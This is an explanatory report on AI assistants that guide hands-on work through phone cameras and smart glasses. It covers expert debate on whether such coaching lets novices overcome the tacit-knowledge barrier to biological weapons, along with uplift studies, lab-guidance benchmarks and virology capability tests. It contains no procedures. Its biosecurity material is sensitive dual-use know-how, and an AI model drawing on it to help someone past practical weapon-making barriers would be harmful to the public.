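# AI assistants that guide hazardous physical work through a phone camera: risks, safeguards and tests

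## What is AI guidance for physical work, and why is it a safety question?

AI guidance for physical work is help that an AI model gives a person during a hands-on task, such as running an experiment, replacing a part or dressing a wound. Early chatbots gave this help as written steps in answer to a typed question. General-purpose models now also take in photographs and live video and answer aloud in many languages, so they can comment on the work as it happens. Researchers have begun to ask whether this lets untrained people do dangerous things, and whether it gets well-meaning people hurt. Most of their evidence so far comes from biology laboratories.

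A student is doing a titration, adding liquid from a graduated tube to a flask until an indicator changes colour. The worksheet says to stop at the first faint pink that lasts, but the liquid in her flask is a deep purplish red. She points her phone at the bench and asks why it looks wrong. A good answer would be that she has gone past the end point, that the tap is open too far, and that she should keep this run as a rough reading, start again and slow down to single drops near the end.

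The software behind such an answer is a vision-language model, an AI model that takes images or video frames together with text and answers in text or speech. A live camera assistant is a phone or smart-glasses service that uses such a model to process images of the user's surroundings and talk with the user as they work. With Google's Search Live, for example, the user opens the Google app, switches on the camera, asks a question aloud and hears a reply. ARY News' *Google Search Live Expands Globally to Over 200 Countries* (2026) repeats Google's own example of putting up a shelving unit.

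The worksheet told the student what to do, and she could probably have recited it, but she didn't know how faint "faint" is or how fast the last drops go by. A teacher beside her would have judged both by looking. Practical skill that people learn by doing or watching, and find hard to put into written instructions, is called tacit knowledge. Troubleshooting means finding out why a procedure went wrong and what to change. A printed procedure can include some troubleshooting advice, but only for failures its author foresaw, and the reader still has to recognise which one has occurred. An assistant with a camera can at least try to recognise it for her.

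### Why specialists treat skill as the barrier

Researchers have long studied the link between tacit knowledge and danger in biological weapons. Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, a biodefence scholar, thinks policy experts have long misjudged these weapons because they reason from nuclear ones. According to George Mason University's (2024) summary of her view, the main difficulty with nuclear weapons is getting scarce materials, while with biological weapons it is acquiring the necessary knowledge. In an interview, Hear This Idea's *Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley on Barriers to Bioweapons*, she says the equipment is sold openly because it is dual-use (useful for both legitimate and harmful purposes), and observers wrongly conclude that anyone who can buy it can make a weapon.

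The strongest evidence in Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's *Rethinking the De-skilling Narrative in AI and Biological Weapons Policy* is a Soviet case. An institute in Russia designed a weapon and sent extensive protocols and samples to a production plant in Kazakhstan, but the plant's staff could not make it work. Production took five years to achieve. The gaps in knowledge closed only when a team from the institute came to work alongside the staff, and fitting the process to the plant's equipment, people and local conditions took three additional years of testing. The final product differed from the original design. The case is hard to dismiss because the staff were professionals who had the designers' own paperwork. However, it involved industrial production by a state, and a small group today would attempt something different with better commercial tools, so the case doesn't show how difficult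 the work would be for them.

The claim is more familiar at the scale of a single laboratory bench. Olvera writes in *Tacit Knowledge* that delicate laboratory work demands muscle memory and sense memory, which people get from mentors. An analysis from the University of Cambridge calls the move from design to the physical world "a significant pinch point". *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues, 2025), from Los Alamos National Laboratory in the United States, starts from the premise that skill, more than knowledge, is often the main obstacle for an untrained person in biology.

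If that is right, a model that only recites procedures adds little to what a library offers, though one that watches and corrects the work might add more. Righetti (2025), in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, describes an "AI Lab Coach", a future system that teaches specialised laboratory skills, supplies detailed protocols and troubleshoots failed experiments. He considers a case in which AI systems enable a further 10 percent of people with a science or engineering bachelor's degree to do the laboratory part of building a virus, and also help them plan an attack. Without new countermeasures, he estimates, the yearly chance that a lone attacker or a tiny group causes an epidemic would rise from about 0.15 percent to about 1 percent. His 90 percent range for the second figure is 0.15 to 13 percent. The six subject experts and five forecasters who reviewed the work gave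 somewhat lower estimates, with a rise from 0.1 to 0.6 percent. These are structured guesses about a hypothetical system, but they show how much of the risk depends on a single quantity, the share of untrained people whom AI help would enable to complete the practical work.

Ben Ouagrham-Gormley doubts that AI help would enable many novices to make a weapon. Even correct instructions do not give a novice the skill to carry them out, and a novice cannot tell good advice from bad. Experts are unaware of some of their own skills and pass them on only by working alongside others for a long time. Other skills belong to a team and are lost when it breaks up. Making an agent is also only one stage of making a weapon, and each later stage requires its own skills.

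She concedes that one form of tacit knowledge can become explicit when scientists work side by side and talk directly. The visitors to the Soviet plant could watch the staff, tell them what they were doing wrong and demonstrate with their own hands, and they stayed. A live camera assistant can try to watch and correct, but it cannot demonstrate, feel how stiff a valve is or smell that something has spoiled. The dispute therefore depends on how much of the barrier consists of mistakes that an onlooker could spot and put into words. The Soviet cases can't answer this, because no Soviet plant had such a tool. Righetti himself rates expert agreement on the difficulty of the laboratory steps as medium and the evidence as limited.

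Experiments can test this more directly by measuring novice uplift, which is how much better untrained people do at a task with an AI model than with the internet alone. The comparison with the internet is essential because a novice who succeeds with a chatbot might also have succeeded with a search engine and some videos. Many studies test only whether AI access improves a written plan. Romero-Severson and colleagues reserve the term "real uplift" for cases where the person can then do the task in an actual laboratory. Their pilot put ten laboratory employees with no bench experience through a harmless procedure. The group was too small to support firm conclusions, but the pilot showed that such a test is feasible.

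### Two routes to harm

A live camera assistant can contribute to harm by teaching a malicious user the skill they lack to make or do something dangerous. Such events are rare, but the victims are other people, possibly a great many of them. Whether one happens depends on the barriers just described and on intent to harm, which few people have.

An AI assistant can also contribute to harm that the user doesn't intend. Someone fixing a heater or following a class experiment may get guidance that is wrong, or that omits a step an expert would always include. The victim is usually the user or someone in the same room. Each accident is small by comparison with intentional harm, but many people are exposed. In early sessions at Los Alamos with a version of ChatGPT that handled video and speech, the assistant frequently told volunteers to press a red button on equipment that had no red button.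 That mistake would at worst cause confusion, but an equally confident mistake about a valve or a fuse could injure someone.

Ben Ouagrham-Gormley argues that beginners cannot recognise a bad instruction. This is reassuring when the beginner is a would-be attacker, whose experiment will probably fail, but it is the main safety problem for an honest beginner, who will follow the bad instruction too.

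Guarding against malicious users can conflict with protecting honest ones. Refusing to help is the obvious remedy against a user who means harm, but it can also endanger an honest user. Suppose someone has already taken the cover off a light switch and asks the assistant which wire goes where. If it refuses, she may well go ahead and guess, without being advised to cut the power first. To protect honest users, a developer will want the model to notice slips sooner, ask about anything it cannot see and supply steps the user forgot. Each of these improvements would also make it a better coach for someone with bad intentions.

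Withholding the procedure but still giving the safety advice works well for the light switch, because telling people to cut the power doesn't help anyone carry out an attack. It works less well in biology. Righetti lists avoiding infecting oneself among the practical skills that someone building a pathogen would need, so some safety advice would also help that person. A rule that suits household repairs may therefore be wrong for a laboratory, and the assistant has to judge which setting it is seeing from a few seconds of video.

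Romero-Severson and colleagues are more hopeful. They report several points in a person's interaction with the model where controls might limit malicious use without restricting beneficial use. However, this is an impression from watching volunteers. Their pilot compared people with and without AI and did not test any such controls.

### How common it is, and what people gain from it

The company statements and news reports of late 2026 give no separate figure for people who use a live camera for physical work. The available figures count people who could do so. Google's AI assistant, the Gemini app, has reached one billion users, according to the Associated Press' *Google misses revenue expectations, Alphabet stock sinks in early after-hours trading* (2026). Rijo (2026), in *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn*, adds that these are monthly users, up from 650 million a year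 earlier. They do not all get the same help, because since 9 October 2026 free accounts have had access only to Flash-Lite, the lightest of the models that Google had offered them (Rijo, 2026).

Camera features have spread just as widely. Until March 2026, Search Live worked only in the United States and India. It is now open to people in more than 200 countries and territories, according to Google's *Search Live is expanding globally*, and uses a speech model that the company describes as inherently multilingual. In India, where the service had started in English and Hindi, Google's *Search Live comes to more Indian languages* (2026) announced further languages at the same time. Free Press Journal's *Google's AI Push Is Lifting Search* cites chief executive Sundar Pichai's October 2026 figures of more than 50 billion visual searches a month, and voice, images or documents in one of every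 five searches in AI Mode, Google's conversational search. Google (2024) had reported over 20 billion visual searches a month for its Lens feature alone. The two counts may not cover the same products, and a visual search can be a photo of a pair of shoes, but the figures show that people now routinely point a camera at something and ask about it.

Smart glasses are a much smaller business, and for now almost everyone who gets guidance through a camera gets it through a phone. Glasses suit physical work better because, as *AI Smart Glasses for Wearable Intelligence* (Yuan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) notes, they capture the wearer's viewpoint and leave both hands free. According to UploadVR's *Meta & EssilorLuxottica Sold 7 Million Smart Glasses In 2025*, Meta and its partner EssilorLuxottica sold more than 7 million pairs in 2025 and perhaps 9 million since late 2023. Growth has since slowed.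 EssilorLuxottica's revenue from wearables, which include glasses with hearing features, was €486 million in the third quarter of 2026, up 20 percent from a year earlier, according to World Journal's *不靠AI放閃 傳統眼鏡擦亮雷朋母公司上季業績*. But companies are still launching new models. Yuan and colleagues list five notable ones released by five different brands between March and June 2026, and Google plans to launch glasses with Gemini by the end of the year, as Lo Nostro reported for Reuters in *Ray-Ban maker's shares jump as strong eyewear sales temper AI glasses worries*.

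Most of this use is harmless, and some of it meets a real need, as in teaching laboratories. In *Advancing Lab-Based Guidance Using an AI-Driven Virtual Assistant*, Maher, Bouchard and Shen (2026) describe classes at Imperial College London in which one instructor supports more than 80 students, all running different experiments, so students wait for help and lose track of their work. They say a general chatbot that cannot see a student's data gives confident answers that are often wrong for that experiment. Their own assistant accepts speech and uploaded images, reads the student's measurements and checks its answers against material the course leader has approved. It has not yet been properly evaluated. They promise that approved material will back every answer, set a target of 85 percent for the pilot, and acknowledge that some errors will get through.

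Without an AI assistant, people doing repair or assembly often have to stop work to look at a leaflet or a video that shows a different model of the appliance. Yuan and colleagues list industrial support, daily life and accessibility among the main uses for AI glasses. A blind person working alone without an assistant has few ways to find out which of two cables is loose.

The case for guidance is strongest in first aid, which also leaves the least room for mistakes. Ambulance dispatchers already coach callers through chest compressions by telephone, without seeing the patient, because waiting for a trained person would be worse. A camera could show whether the caller's hands are in the right place. If an ambulance is minutes away, the assistant should tell the user to call one and help in the meantime. If no ambulance is coming, the choice is between imperfect guidance and none, and an assistant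 that declines because the scene looks dangerous leaves the bystander to treat the injured person from memory.

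## How does an assistant follow a procedure through a camera?

When the student in the titration example points her phone at the flask, software takes still frames from the video at fixed intervals, often one a second. A part of the model called the encoder turns each frame into tokens, the numerical units the model also uses for words. Her speech goes through a similar conversion. The tokens are added to the context, a running record that also contains the conversation so far and any written instructions. The model uses the context to produce its next output, which may be a sentence of advice or nothing.

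In *EgoVoice*, Kim (2026) built a version for smart glasses that decides every second whether to speak. The model receives one frame and one second of sound, then outputs either a "keep listening" marker or a "speak" marker followed by the words and the voice. Kim trained it on HoloAssist, a collection of egocentric video (filmed from the worker's point of view) in which a human instructor watches someone do a manual task and talks them through it. The collection is 166 hours long, according to the survey *Vision-Language Models for Egocentric Video* (2026).

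To judge the work, the model also needs a description of how it should be done. Pouring water into a bowl, for example, looks fine on video and is a mistake only if the instructions name a different bowl. In *Online Mistake Detection in Instruction-Conditioned Procedural Video*, Feldman, Shimshoni and Dror (2026) give their model a list of instructions and up to 12 of its own earlier findings. The system starts with five seconds of video and adds five more at a time until it finds a completed attempt at an action. It then matches the attempt to an instruction, marks its start and end, and labels it as correct, done differently, failed, or a repair of an earlier failure. An action that matches no instruction counts as an addition.

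Skipped steps are harder to detect because they leave no footage. Feldman and colleagues' system waits until the video ends to decide which steps are missing, since the user might still do them. That delay is tolerable in cooking, but in hazardous work the missing step may be the one that makes the next step safe, such as cutting the power before touching a wire, and a warning at the end would come too late. A live assistant would have to warn the user when a step seems to have been skipped, even though some of those warnings will be wrong.

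### What gets lost between the bench and the model

The model can't see anything that happens between two frames, which in a titration can include the last few drops. In *GuideMe*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) measured a related effect on a benchmark of 2,458 videos of cooking, handling objects, daily tasks and fitness. When they queried Google's Gemini 3 Pro every two seconds instead of every second, its overall score fell from 47.9 to 40.8 out of 100, which they attributed to missed fast actions. Querying it every half second doubled the cost and brought no improvement.

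Delay does more damage. *Interactive Visual Gym* (Zheng, Ma and colleagues, 2026) tests assistants in a simulated kitchen, a simulated flat and a copy of a phone's settings menu. A second AI model plays the user, who follows or questions the advice and makes mistakes that the researchers have scheduled. The assistant receives pictures of the scene and has to guide the user through the task within a time limit, usually about twice what a faultless run would take. In one version of the test, every reply arrives after the same short delay. In the other, the researchers timed how long each model actually took to answer and let the user carry on working in the meantime.

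| Model (cooking tasks, percent) | Finished in time, fixed delay | Finished in time, real delay | Mistakes identified, fixed delay | Mistakes identified, real delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 60.9 | 33.1 | 80.2 | 66.9 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 57.1 | 31.8 | 86.0 | 64.2 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 40.2 | 28.4 | 80.4 | 63.6 |
| Muse Glimmer | 40.7 | 42.7 | 60.5 | 60.7 |
| GPT-Realtime 2.1 | 33.3 | 22.0 | 68.0 | 60.6 |
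| Gemini 3.8 Live | 26.2 | 22.2 | 58.5 | 53.0 |

The strongest models lose the most because they take the longest to answer. The warning was often right but reached the user after the mistake. Speech adds more delay because a spoken sentence takes time to play, so Kim also measures whether the assistant finishes talking before the user's next action begins.

Muse Glimmer, a model from Meta, ranked first when real delay was counted, yet fewer than 30 percent of its replies passed a check for factual accuracy. The simulated user evidently completed many tasks despite the advice, so the share of tasks finished is a poor measure of the guidance's quality.

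The assistant's memory is also limited. Video produces tokens quickly, so developers usually keep only a recent stretch of it, along with a text record of what the assistant has already said. When Liu and colleagues gave Gemini 3 Pro the last 30, 60 and 120 seconds of video, it scored 40.3, 44.8 and 47.6. Errors in the text record also build up. In the standard test, the researchers supplied a correct record of the conversation, and Doubao-Seed-1.8, a model from the Chinese company ByteDance, wrongly stayed silent at 6.1 percent of the test moments. When they substituted the model's own earlier output, that figure rose to 50.9 percent.

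Short memory makes an assistant bad at counting. In Zheng and colleagues' kitchen study, the simulated user sometimes asked how many times something had happened. Gemini 4 Argon answered 52.8 percent of these questions correctly, GPT-6 Astra 34.8 percent and Claude Opus 5.5 28.3 percent. Someone who needs to know how many measures they have added would do better to keep a written tally than to ask the assistant.

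A mistake also changes what counts as correct afterwards. If the user has added twice the required amount of something, the next printed step may no longer be right. The system in *PROVIA* (Wen, Yang and colleagues, 2026) therefore tracks the state of the work and interprets each later step based on what the user has done so far.

More frames and faster replies don't help with things the camera can't show. A hand may cover the part that matters, or a lid may hide the contents. A live wire looks like a dead one, and many clear liquids look like water. In these cases, the assistant has to ask the user to move the camera, read out a label or take a measurement. If it guesses, it may give a useless instruction, like the one at Los Alamos to press a button that didn't exist.

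### Recognising, tracking, catching errors and interrupting

To guide someone through a procedure, a model has to recognise the objects on the bench, track which step the user has reached, detect errors and choose when to interrupt. Researchers mostly test these abilities separately, and scores tend to get lower from the first ability to the last.

*SUPERGLASSES* (2026) tests recognition with 2,422 real images from smart glasses, paired with questions across 14 subject areas. It tested 26 models and found that they fell far short of what wearers would need. The paper's own system, which adds a search for outside knowledge, beat OpenAI's GPT-4o, now an old model, by only 2.19 percent. Zheng and colleagues offer a newer, broader measure, the share of replies that agree with a simulator's record of the scene. In the simulated kitchen, Gemini 3.8 Flash reached 83.5 percent, GPT-6 Astra 80.5 and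 Claude Opus 5.5 69.3. Even the best model therefore got something wrong in about one reply in six, in a kitchen tidier than a real one.

Step tracking looks close to solved under favourable conditions. Feldman and colleagues tested two designs on EgoPER, a set of 389 egocentric videos of people making coffee, tea and three simple dishes. For finding the steps and placing them in time, the designs reached F1 scores of 93.6 and 92.1 percent. F1 falls when a system misses something or reports something that isn't there. But the models had been trained on the same five recipes, so the scores are little evidence of how well they would track an unfamiliar procedure.

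The same models did worse at Feldman and colleagues' other task, finding mistakes. The better design reached 84.1 percent overall but only 56.4 percent on slips, the errors a user would most want to hear about. A slip is a failure that someone has to repair before the step achieves its purpose. The result is also uncertain, because the test set included only 25 videos with mistakes.

A more basic problem with error-detection scores is that a rule can score well without using the video. Chen (2026), in *Speak When You See It*, wrote a timer that raises an alarm 25 seconds into every step and declares the step finished at 30 seconds. On Ego-MC-Bench, a benchmark of guided physical tasks, the timer scored a mistake F1 of 0.373 on a scale from 0 to 1, while no published model had done better than 0.27. The timer would be worthless as an assistant, since it never confirmed a step at the right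 time. It scores well on mistakes because the benchmark accepts any alarm within 15 seconds of the marked error, and errors tend to be marked in predictable places. In a related set of cooking videos, 91 percent of errors are marked exactly at the end of a step. Wen and colleagues found a similar flaw in tests that cut each recording off at its first mistake, where a rule based on time alone is always right.

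So a good score may show only that a model has learned the usual timing of the recordings. To address this, Chen trained a small model on pairs of moments from the same recording, equally far into their steps, where one step was finished and the other wasn't. Timing can't distinguish the two moments, so the model has to use the picture. After training on 209 videos, it ranked the finished step above the unfinished one in 90 to 92 percent of test pairs, and did the equivalent for mistakes in 75 to 77 percent. This is the best evidence here that a model can learn to judge progress from what is in the frame. It also suggests that recognizing a mistake is harder than recognizing a finished step.

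Error benchmarks are becoming broader. *EgoErrorVQA* (2026) covers 31 kinds of activity in four kinds of setting. However, its questions and answers imitate a user consulting an assistant, and a user who asks what went wrong has already noticed that something is wrong.

The last ability is choosing when to interrupt, which general models do badly. Liu and colleagues tested each model at moments when a good coach would speak and at moments when one would keep quiet. Gemini 3 Pro had the best balance, but it was wrong at 41 percent of the test moments, compared with 50 percent for a coin toss. It was silent when it should have spoken at 22.0 percent of all the moments, and it spoke when it should have been silent at 19.0 percent. Its replies scored 33.0 out of 100 for routine instructions and 20.2 for pointing out errors, which matters more. Chen later calculated that an assistant that never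 speaks would match or beat 11 of the 13 results on *GuideMe*'s timing measures.

Rewording the model's instructions doesn't fix this. In *Pro²Assist* (2026), the usual prompting techniques improved results by only 3 to 5 percent. Further training can improve some results while worsening others. Zheng and colleagues trained a small model in their kitchen, rewarding it mainly for finished tasks and penalizing false alarms. In one comparison, the share of tasks finished in time rose from 64.4 to 67.8 percent and false alarms fell from 517 to 391, but the share of mistakes it identified dropped from 43.0 to 28.7 percent. The model had learned to stay silent when its confidence was low. That trade-off may be acceptable for a recipe, but it plainly isn't for mains wiring.

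Human instructors decide when to interrupt by how serious the mistake is. In the HoloAssist recordings, Chen notes, they step in at once for critical mistakes. The F1 scores above give no extra weight to dangerous mistakes, so tuning an assistant to them does not train it to treat a mistake with a live wire as more serious than picking up the wrong spoon. Designers can add their own rules. *ProcAgent* (2026) describes an assistant that records confirmed progress silently and interrupts only when the video shows a likely departure from the procedure. If the video doesn't match the procedure, the user has the final say. This protects a competent user from the model's errors, but it protects a beginner less, because a beginner may overrule a correct warning.

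### LabOS, an assistant built for the laboratory

*LabOS* (Cong, Smerkous and colleagues, 2025), from a team led from Stanford and Princeton, is the most developed attempt to do all this in a wet lab, where people handle living cells, liquids and chemicals. Smart glasses display a written protocol step by step while a camera in the frame films the wearer's hands. The glasses send the video to a server in clips of 5 to 10 seconds. A vision-language model examines each clip at four frames a second, compares the actions with the protocol, and returns a message that the glasses show or read out. The wearer might learn that they have broken sterile technique or left a sample for the wrong length of time.

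The glasses weigh less than 85 grams and run for a little over two hours on a battery. The model can examine a clip only once it is complete, so a mistake in the first second is several seconds old when analysis begins. This is fast enough to save an experiment that has deviated from the procedure, but too slow to prevent a splash.

Before building their own model, Cong and colleagues tested whether existing ones were good enough. To create a benchmark called LabSuperVision, seven researchers filmed their real work with glasses or action cameras. The team reports more than 240 first-person sessions in the paper's introduction but more than 200 in its methods. Most sessions last between 2 and 10 minutes, and the longest lasts 45. Each has an expert's reference protocol, and five experts marked the steps, errors and important settings. Given a video, a model had to either write out the procedure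 or find the researcher's mistakes. The five experts scored the answers from 0 to 5, and GPT-5 scored them separately by the same rules.

General models did poorly. Gemini 2.5 Pro was best at writing out the procedure, scoring 2.86 out of 5, and Nvidia's Cosmos-Reason-1 scored 2.24. Leading models such as Gemini and GPT-4o scored only about 2 at finding errors. Tests in materials-science laboratories had similar results, which is some evidence that the models have difficulty watching fine manual work in general, not just in biology.

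The team then trained a specialised model, LabOS-VLM, starting from the openly available Qwen-VL and using LabSuperVision and two existing collections of laboratory video. First they trained it on expert examples. Then they had it produce several answers to each prompt and rewarded those that were accurate, safe and detailed. They set aside a tenth of the material for the final test. On that tenth, the largest version exceeded 90 percent accuracy in error detection and beat GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro on every measure.

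The improvement is probably real, since training on close-up laboratory video should help a model with similar video. The 90 percent figure is less certain. A tenth of LabSuperVision is only about two dozen sessions, from the same small group of researchers as the training material. Cong and colleagues call the measure an accuracy in one place and a detection rate in another. They also don't report how often the model objected to correct work, which is the first number to look for after Chen's result with the timer.

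Scientific American's *AI-powered smart goggles are helping novice scientists perform like experts* reports the most widely repeated claim about LabOS, that junior scientists with one week of training on it got results virtually indistinguishable from those of experts. Their task was to increase the amount of a certain protein in cells. Le Cong, who leads the project, judged the results himself and told the magazine that as a professor he couldn't tell the difference. Neither the article nor the paper gives the number of junior scientists. The paper adds one objective figure, an efficiency of more than 80 percent, measured by the level of the protein in the cells.

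This demonstration is too limited to support the headline. The article and the paper describe no comparison group that spent the same week with a human teacher or a printed protocol, so it's unclear how much the glasses contributed. The participants were early-career scientists in a working laboratory, with experts nearby whose technique the system had recorded for them to follow, so they weren't novices in the sense that matters for misuse. The demonstration suggests that LabOS can help pass a skill from one trained person to another, as its makers intend. Scientific American quotes an outside researcher, Kourosh Darvish of the University of Toronto, who calls the direction promising and stresses the need for common standards and validation.

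### What a phone offered by late 2026

The general models in the LabOS comparison all date from 2025 or earlier, and developers have since replaced them. The scores of about 2 out of 5 for error detection describe GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and don't show what GPT-6 Astra or Claude Opus 5.5 can do. LabOS-VLM's lead is likewise a lead over the older models. Zheng and colleagues' results suggest that newer general models catch many more errors, with Claude Opus 5.5 scoring 86.0 percent in the kitchen under fixed delay. But a simulated burger is much easier to recognize than a few drops of clear liquid in a tube. Running LabSuperVision again with current models would show how much of the gap has closed.

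The models that Google and OpenAI offer for live conversation give up some reasoning ability for speed. In the kitchen, with real delay, Gemini 3.8 Live and GPT-Realtime 2.1 each helped the user finish about 22 percent of tasks in time. In the simulated flat, both succeeded on about 10 percent, and Gemini 3.8 Live identified only 19.8 percent of the mistakes. Every model did badly in the flat, so the time limit or the simulator may be part of the reason. On the phone menus, where each object is a labelled button and the test had no delay, the same two models succeeded about 70 percent of the time. Zheng and colleagues' headline figure of 53.5 percent for Claude Opus 5.5 also combines very different results, averaging 89.3 percent on menus with 14.2 percent in the flat.

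Those tests also queried the live models at regular intervals, whether or not the user had spoken, while in an ordinary session the user usually has to ask for help. Kim gave earlier versions of Gemini Live and OpenAI's live model the name of the task and the full list of steps, and found that existing systems rarely offered useful, well-timed help on their own. The human instructors in the same recordings spoke about 12 times in an average session of four and a half minutes.

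Glasses alone don't remove that difference. In the *VisionClaw* (2026) user study, participants used Gemini Live through Meta's Ray-Ban glasses, which freed their hands but left the same general model behind the camera. LabOS has the protocol loaded from the start, uses a model trained on laboratory video, and checks every clip without waiting for a question. A phone user can supply part of this by reading out the instructions and asking for a check after each step. That works for steps they already have doubts about, but beginners often make their worst mistakes on steps they don't doubt.

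## What do tests on a screen show about AI help in the laboratory?

In most tests of AI help in the laboratory, a model gets a written problem, sometimes with a photograph, and evaluators mark the advice it returns. The model doesn't watch anyone work. Evaluators can repeat such a test on every new model at little cost, without anyone handling anything dangerous. But because nobody follows the advice, a high score doesn't show whether a beginner could have used it.

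### How a bench problem becomes a test item

Suppose a school class is growing baker's yeast on plates of nutrient jelly. According to the worksheet, smooth, cream-coloured dots should appear after two days. One student's plate has the dots, but also a fuzzy green patch near the rim. An evaluator can turn this into a test item by photographing a similar plate and writing the question as a beginner would: "There's a fuzzy green bit on one side. Is that the yeast growing well, and can I still use the plate?"

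The evaluator then writes a rubric, a list of what an answer must contain to earn marks. In this case, an answer might earn one mark for each of five points: the green patch is mould, the cream dots are probably the yeast, the student should keep the lid on and not use the plate, the mould probably got in while the lid was off, and she should start a new plate and open it only briefly. An answer might lose all its marks if it tells her to open the plate and remove the patch.

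A good answer, which earns five out of five, says that the patch is mould, which probably settled while the lid was off, and that the smooth dots look like yeast. It advises her to leave the lid on, hand the plate to the teacher and start another, opening the new one as briefly as she can. A poor answer says that plates can pick up bacteria, mould or stray yeasts, usually through careless handling. This is true and earns a mark for the cause, although a model could have written it without the photograph. The answer then loses that mark by suggesting that she cut out the affected part and carry on.

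Several biologists with doctorates answer the same question, and their average mark becomes the expert baseline. The model answers it many times, because its advice can change from one attempt to the next. If the experts average three marks out of five and the model averages four, an evaluator can report the same result as 80 percent or as 33 percent above the expert baseline.

Marking thousands of answers by hand is slow, so evaluators often have a second language model mark them from the rubric, which adds errors of its own. A lenient grader could give the poor answer a mark for mentioning mould, even though it offered mould as only one of three possibilities. Such a grader can score an answer that lists every possible cause above one that commits to the right cause. This can favour language models, which tend to write longer answers than busy scientists do. Cancelling marks for bad advice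 helps, but only with the mistakes the evaluator thought of.

### The UK AI Security Institute's tests

The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* gives results from questions of this kind for models released up to October 2025. The Institute, a government body, based its image questions on problems a novice meets while following a protocol, such as recognising colonies in a dish, dealing with contamination or reading an instrument. Experts scored 42, 48 and 64 percent on the three tasks, which the Institute does not name. It averaged each model's results over 20 attempts at each task. Until 2025 the models' advice was far worse than what a PhD student in a relevant laboratory would give. In mid-2025 models beat the experts for the first time.

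The experts earned less than half the marks on two of the three tasks, so a model could outscore them and still miss much of what was on the rubric. Those omissions matter more to a beginner, who needs the whole answer, than they do when comparing models with people.

Models had overtaken the experts about a year earlier on questions without pictures. On the UK AI Security Institute's written troubleshooting questions, experts scored 44 percent in biology and 38 percent in chemistry. A model first beat them in mid-2024, and by the time of the report every leading model the Institute tested did so. The best model scored almost 90 percent higher than the experts' 44 percent, or about 83 percent. Language models mark these answers, and the Institute is still working on how to check such graders. Random marking errors are very unlikely to explain so wide a gap, but a consistent bias toward long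 answers might explain part of it.

The Institute also tested non-experts, who wrote a protocol for a virology procedure, some with leading AI models and others with the internet alone. The odds of writing a feasible protocol were 4.7 times as high with AI (confidence interval 2.8 to 7.9), and even the low end of that interval would be a clear benefit. Odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, so this doesn't mean that 4.7 times as many people succeeded. The Institute doesn't give success rates for the two groups. If 20 percent had succeeded with the internet alone, the same ratio would imply 54 percent with AI. If 5 percent had, it would imply about 20 percent.

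The UK AI Security Institute scores protocols that models write on their own out of ten, and a score below five means that at least one essential component is missing. It tested selected protocols in a wet lab to check that the scores matched real results, which is better evidence than a grader's opinion. By this measure, models first wrote feasible protocols in late 2024. Only physical trials can show whether a novice can carry out a protocol. The Institute's *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report* cautions that knowledge alone is far from enough to match the laboratory support a PhD researcher gives.

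### The Virology Capabilities Test

The Institute keeps its image tests private and does not name the models it tested. The Virology Capabilities Test, which also uses images to test troubleshooting, reports scores for named models. SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies catastrophic biological risks, designed it to measure the practical knowledge needed in a virology laboratory, including tacit and visual knowledge. It covers methods with dual-use potential but leaves out overtly hazardous material.

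OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) explains the test's format. Virologists who had a doctorate or were working towards one wrote and reviewed the 322 questions. Each question describes a laboratory situation in detail, sometimes with an image, and lists four to ten statements about it. The model must select all the true statements and no false ones. SecureBio reports separate scores for the full set and a text-only subset.

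A computer can grade this format by comparing the selections with the answer key. But the test gives the model a list of explanations that includes the right one, and the student with the mouldy plate has no such list.

All-or-nothing marking also produces much lower scores than marking each statement separately would. Thirty-six virologists averaged 22.1 percent. If every question had six statements, someone who judged each one correctly 78 percent of the time, independently of the others, would get about 22.5 percent of whole questions right (0.78⁶). OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 55.8 percent, which would correspond to about 91 percent per statement. These conversions are rough, because the real questions vary in length and the statements within a question are related. The model got two and a half times as many whole questions right as the experts did, but on single statements the difference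 might be 91 percent against 78. That would still be fewer than half the experts' errors, so the lead is real, though less dramatic than the whole-question scores suggest.

Models have now outscored the best individual experts as well as the average one. A pre-release version of GPT-5.5, which SecureBio tested in April 2026, scored 52.0 percent, higher than every virologist who had taken the test. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro had already done the same. The experts often answered only some of the questions, so their individual scores are based on fewer answers than the model's.

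### Novices with AI, and the AI alone

These scores show what a model can answer when an expert writes the question. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* ("in silico" means on a computer), Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) studied how much of that ability a novice can use. They used eight sets of tasks, including the Virology Capabilities Test, and allowed up to 13 hours for the most involved tasks.

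Ten people from fields such as philosophy and English worked through the six written and multiple-choice sets over two months, switching between tasks with AI and tasks with the internet alone. Forty-seven people with a science or engineering background and some programming experience did the other two sets, which were long computer tasks. Most did one task each, and access to AI was assigned at random. Those with AI could use several models, including OpenAI's o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and, from halfway through, Claude Opus 4.

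AI access raised novices' accuracy from about 5 percent to over 17 percent. The paper's summary describes novices with AI as 4.16 times more accurate, but 4.16 is an odds ratio (with an interval of 2.63 to 6.87), and accuracy rose between three- and fourfold. On the Virology Capabilities Test, novices scored 5.1 percent with the internet and 27.7 percent with AI, while experts scored 22.2 percent. On a second SecureBio test, about particular human pathogens, AI raised the novices' score from 10.4 to 41.3 percent, compared with 31.0 percent for experts. On a third, about molecular biology, experts outscored novices with AI by 32.5 percent to 25.3 percent.

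The comparison with experts is less impressive than it sounds, because the experts had 15 to 30 minutes for each question and could not use AI or consult colleagues. It would be fairer to compare the models with virologists who had an afternoon and could use the same models, but the study did not include any. The comparison with the internet group is more reliable, although the results for six of the eight sets depend on the same ten people.

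AI did not help novices on one test, a long virology design task. They scored 53.4 percent with it and 58.2 percent without it, a statistically insignificant difference. Zhang and colleagues gave all participants the published paper on which the task was based, and suspect that this removed the hardest part, finding the paper. They also accidentally left out part of the instructions, so the result is weak evidence.

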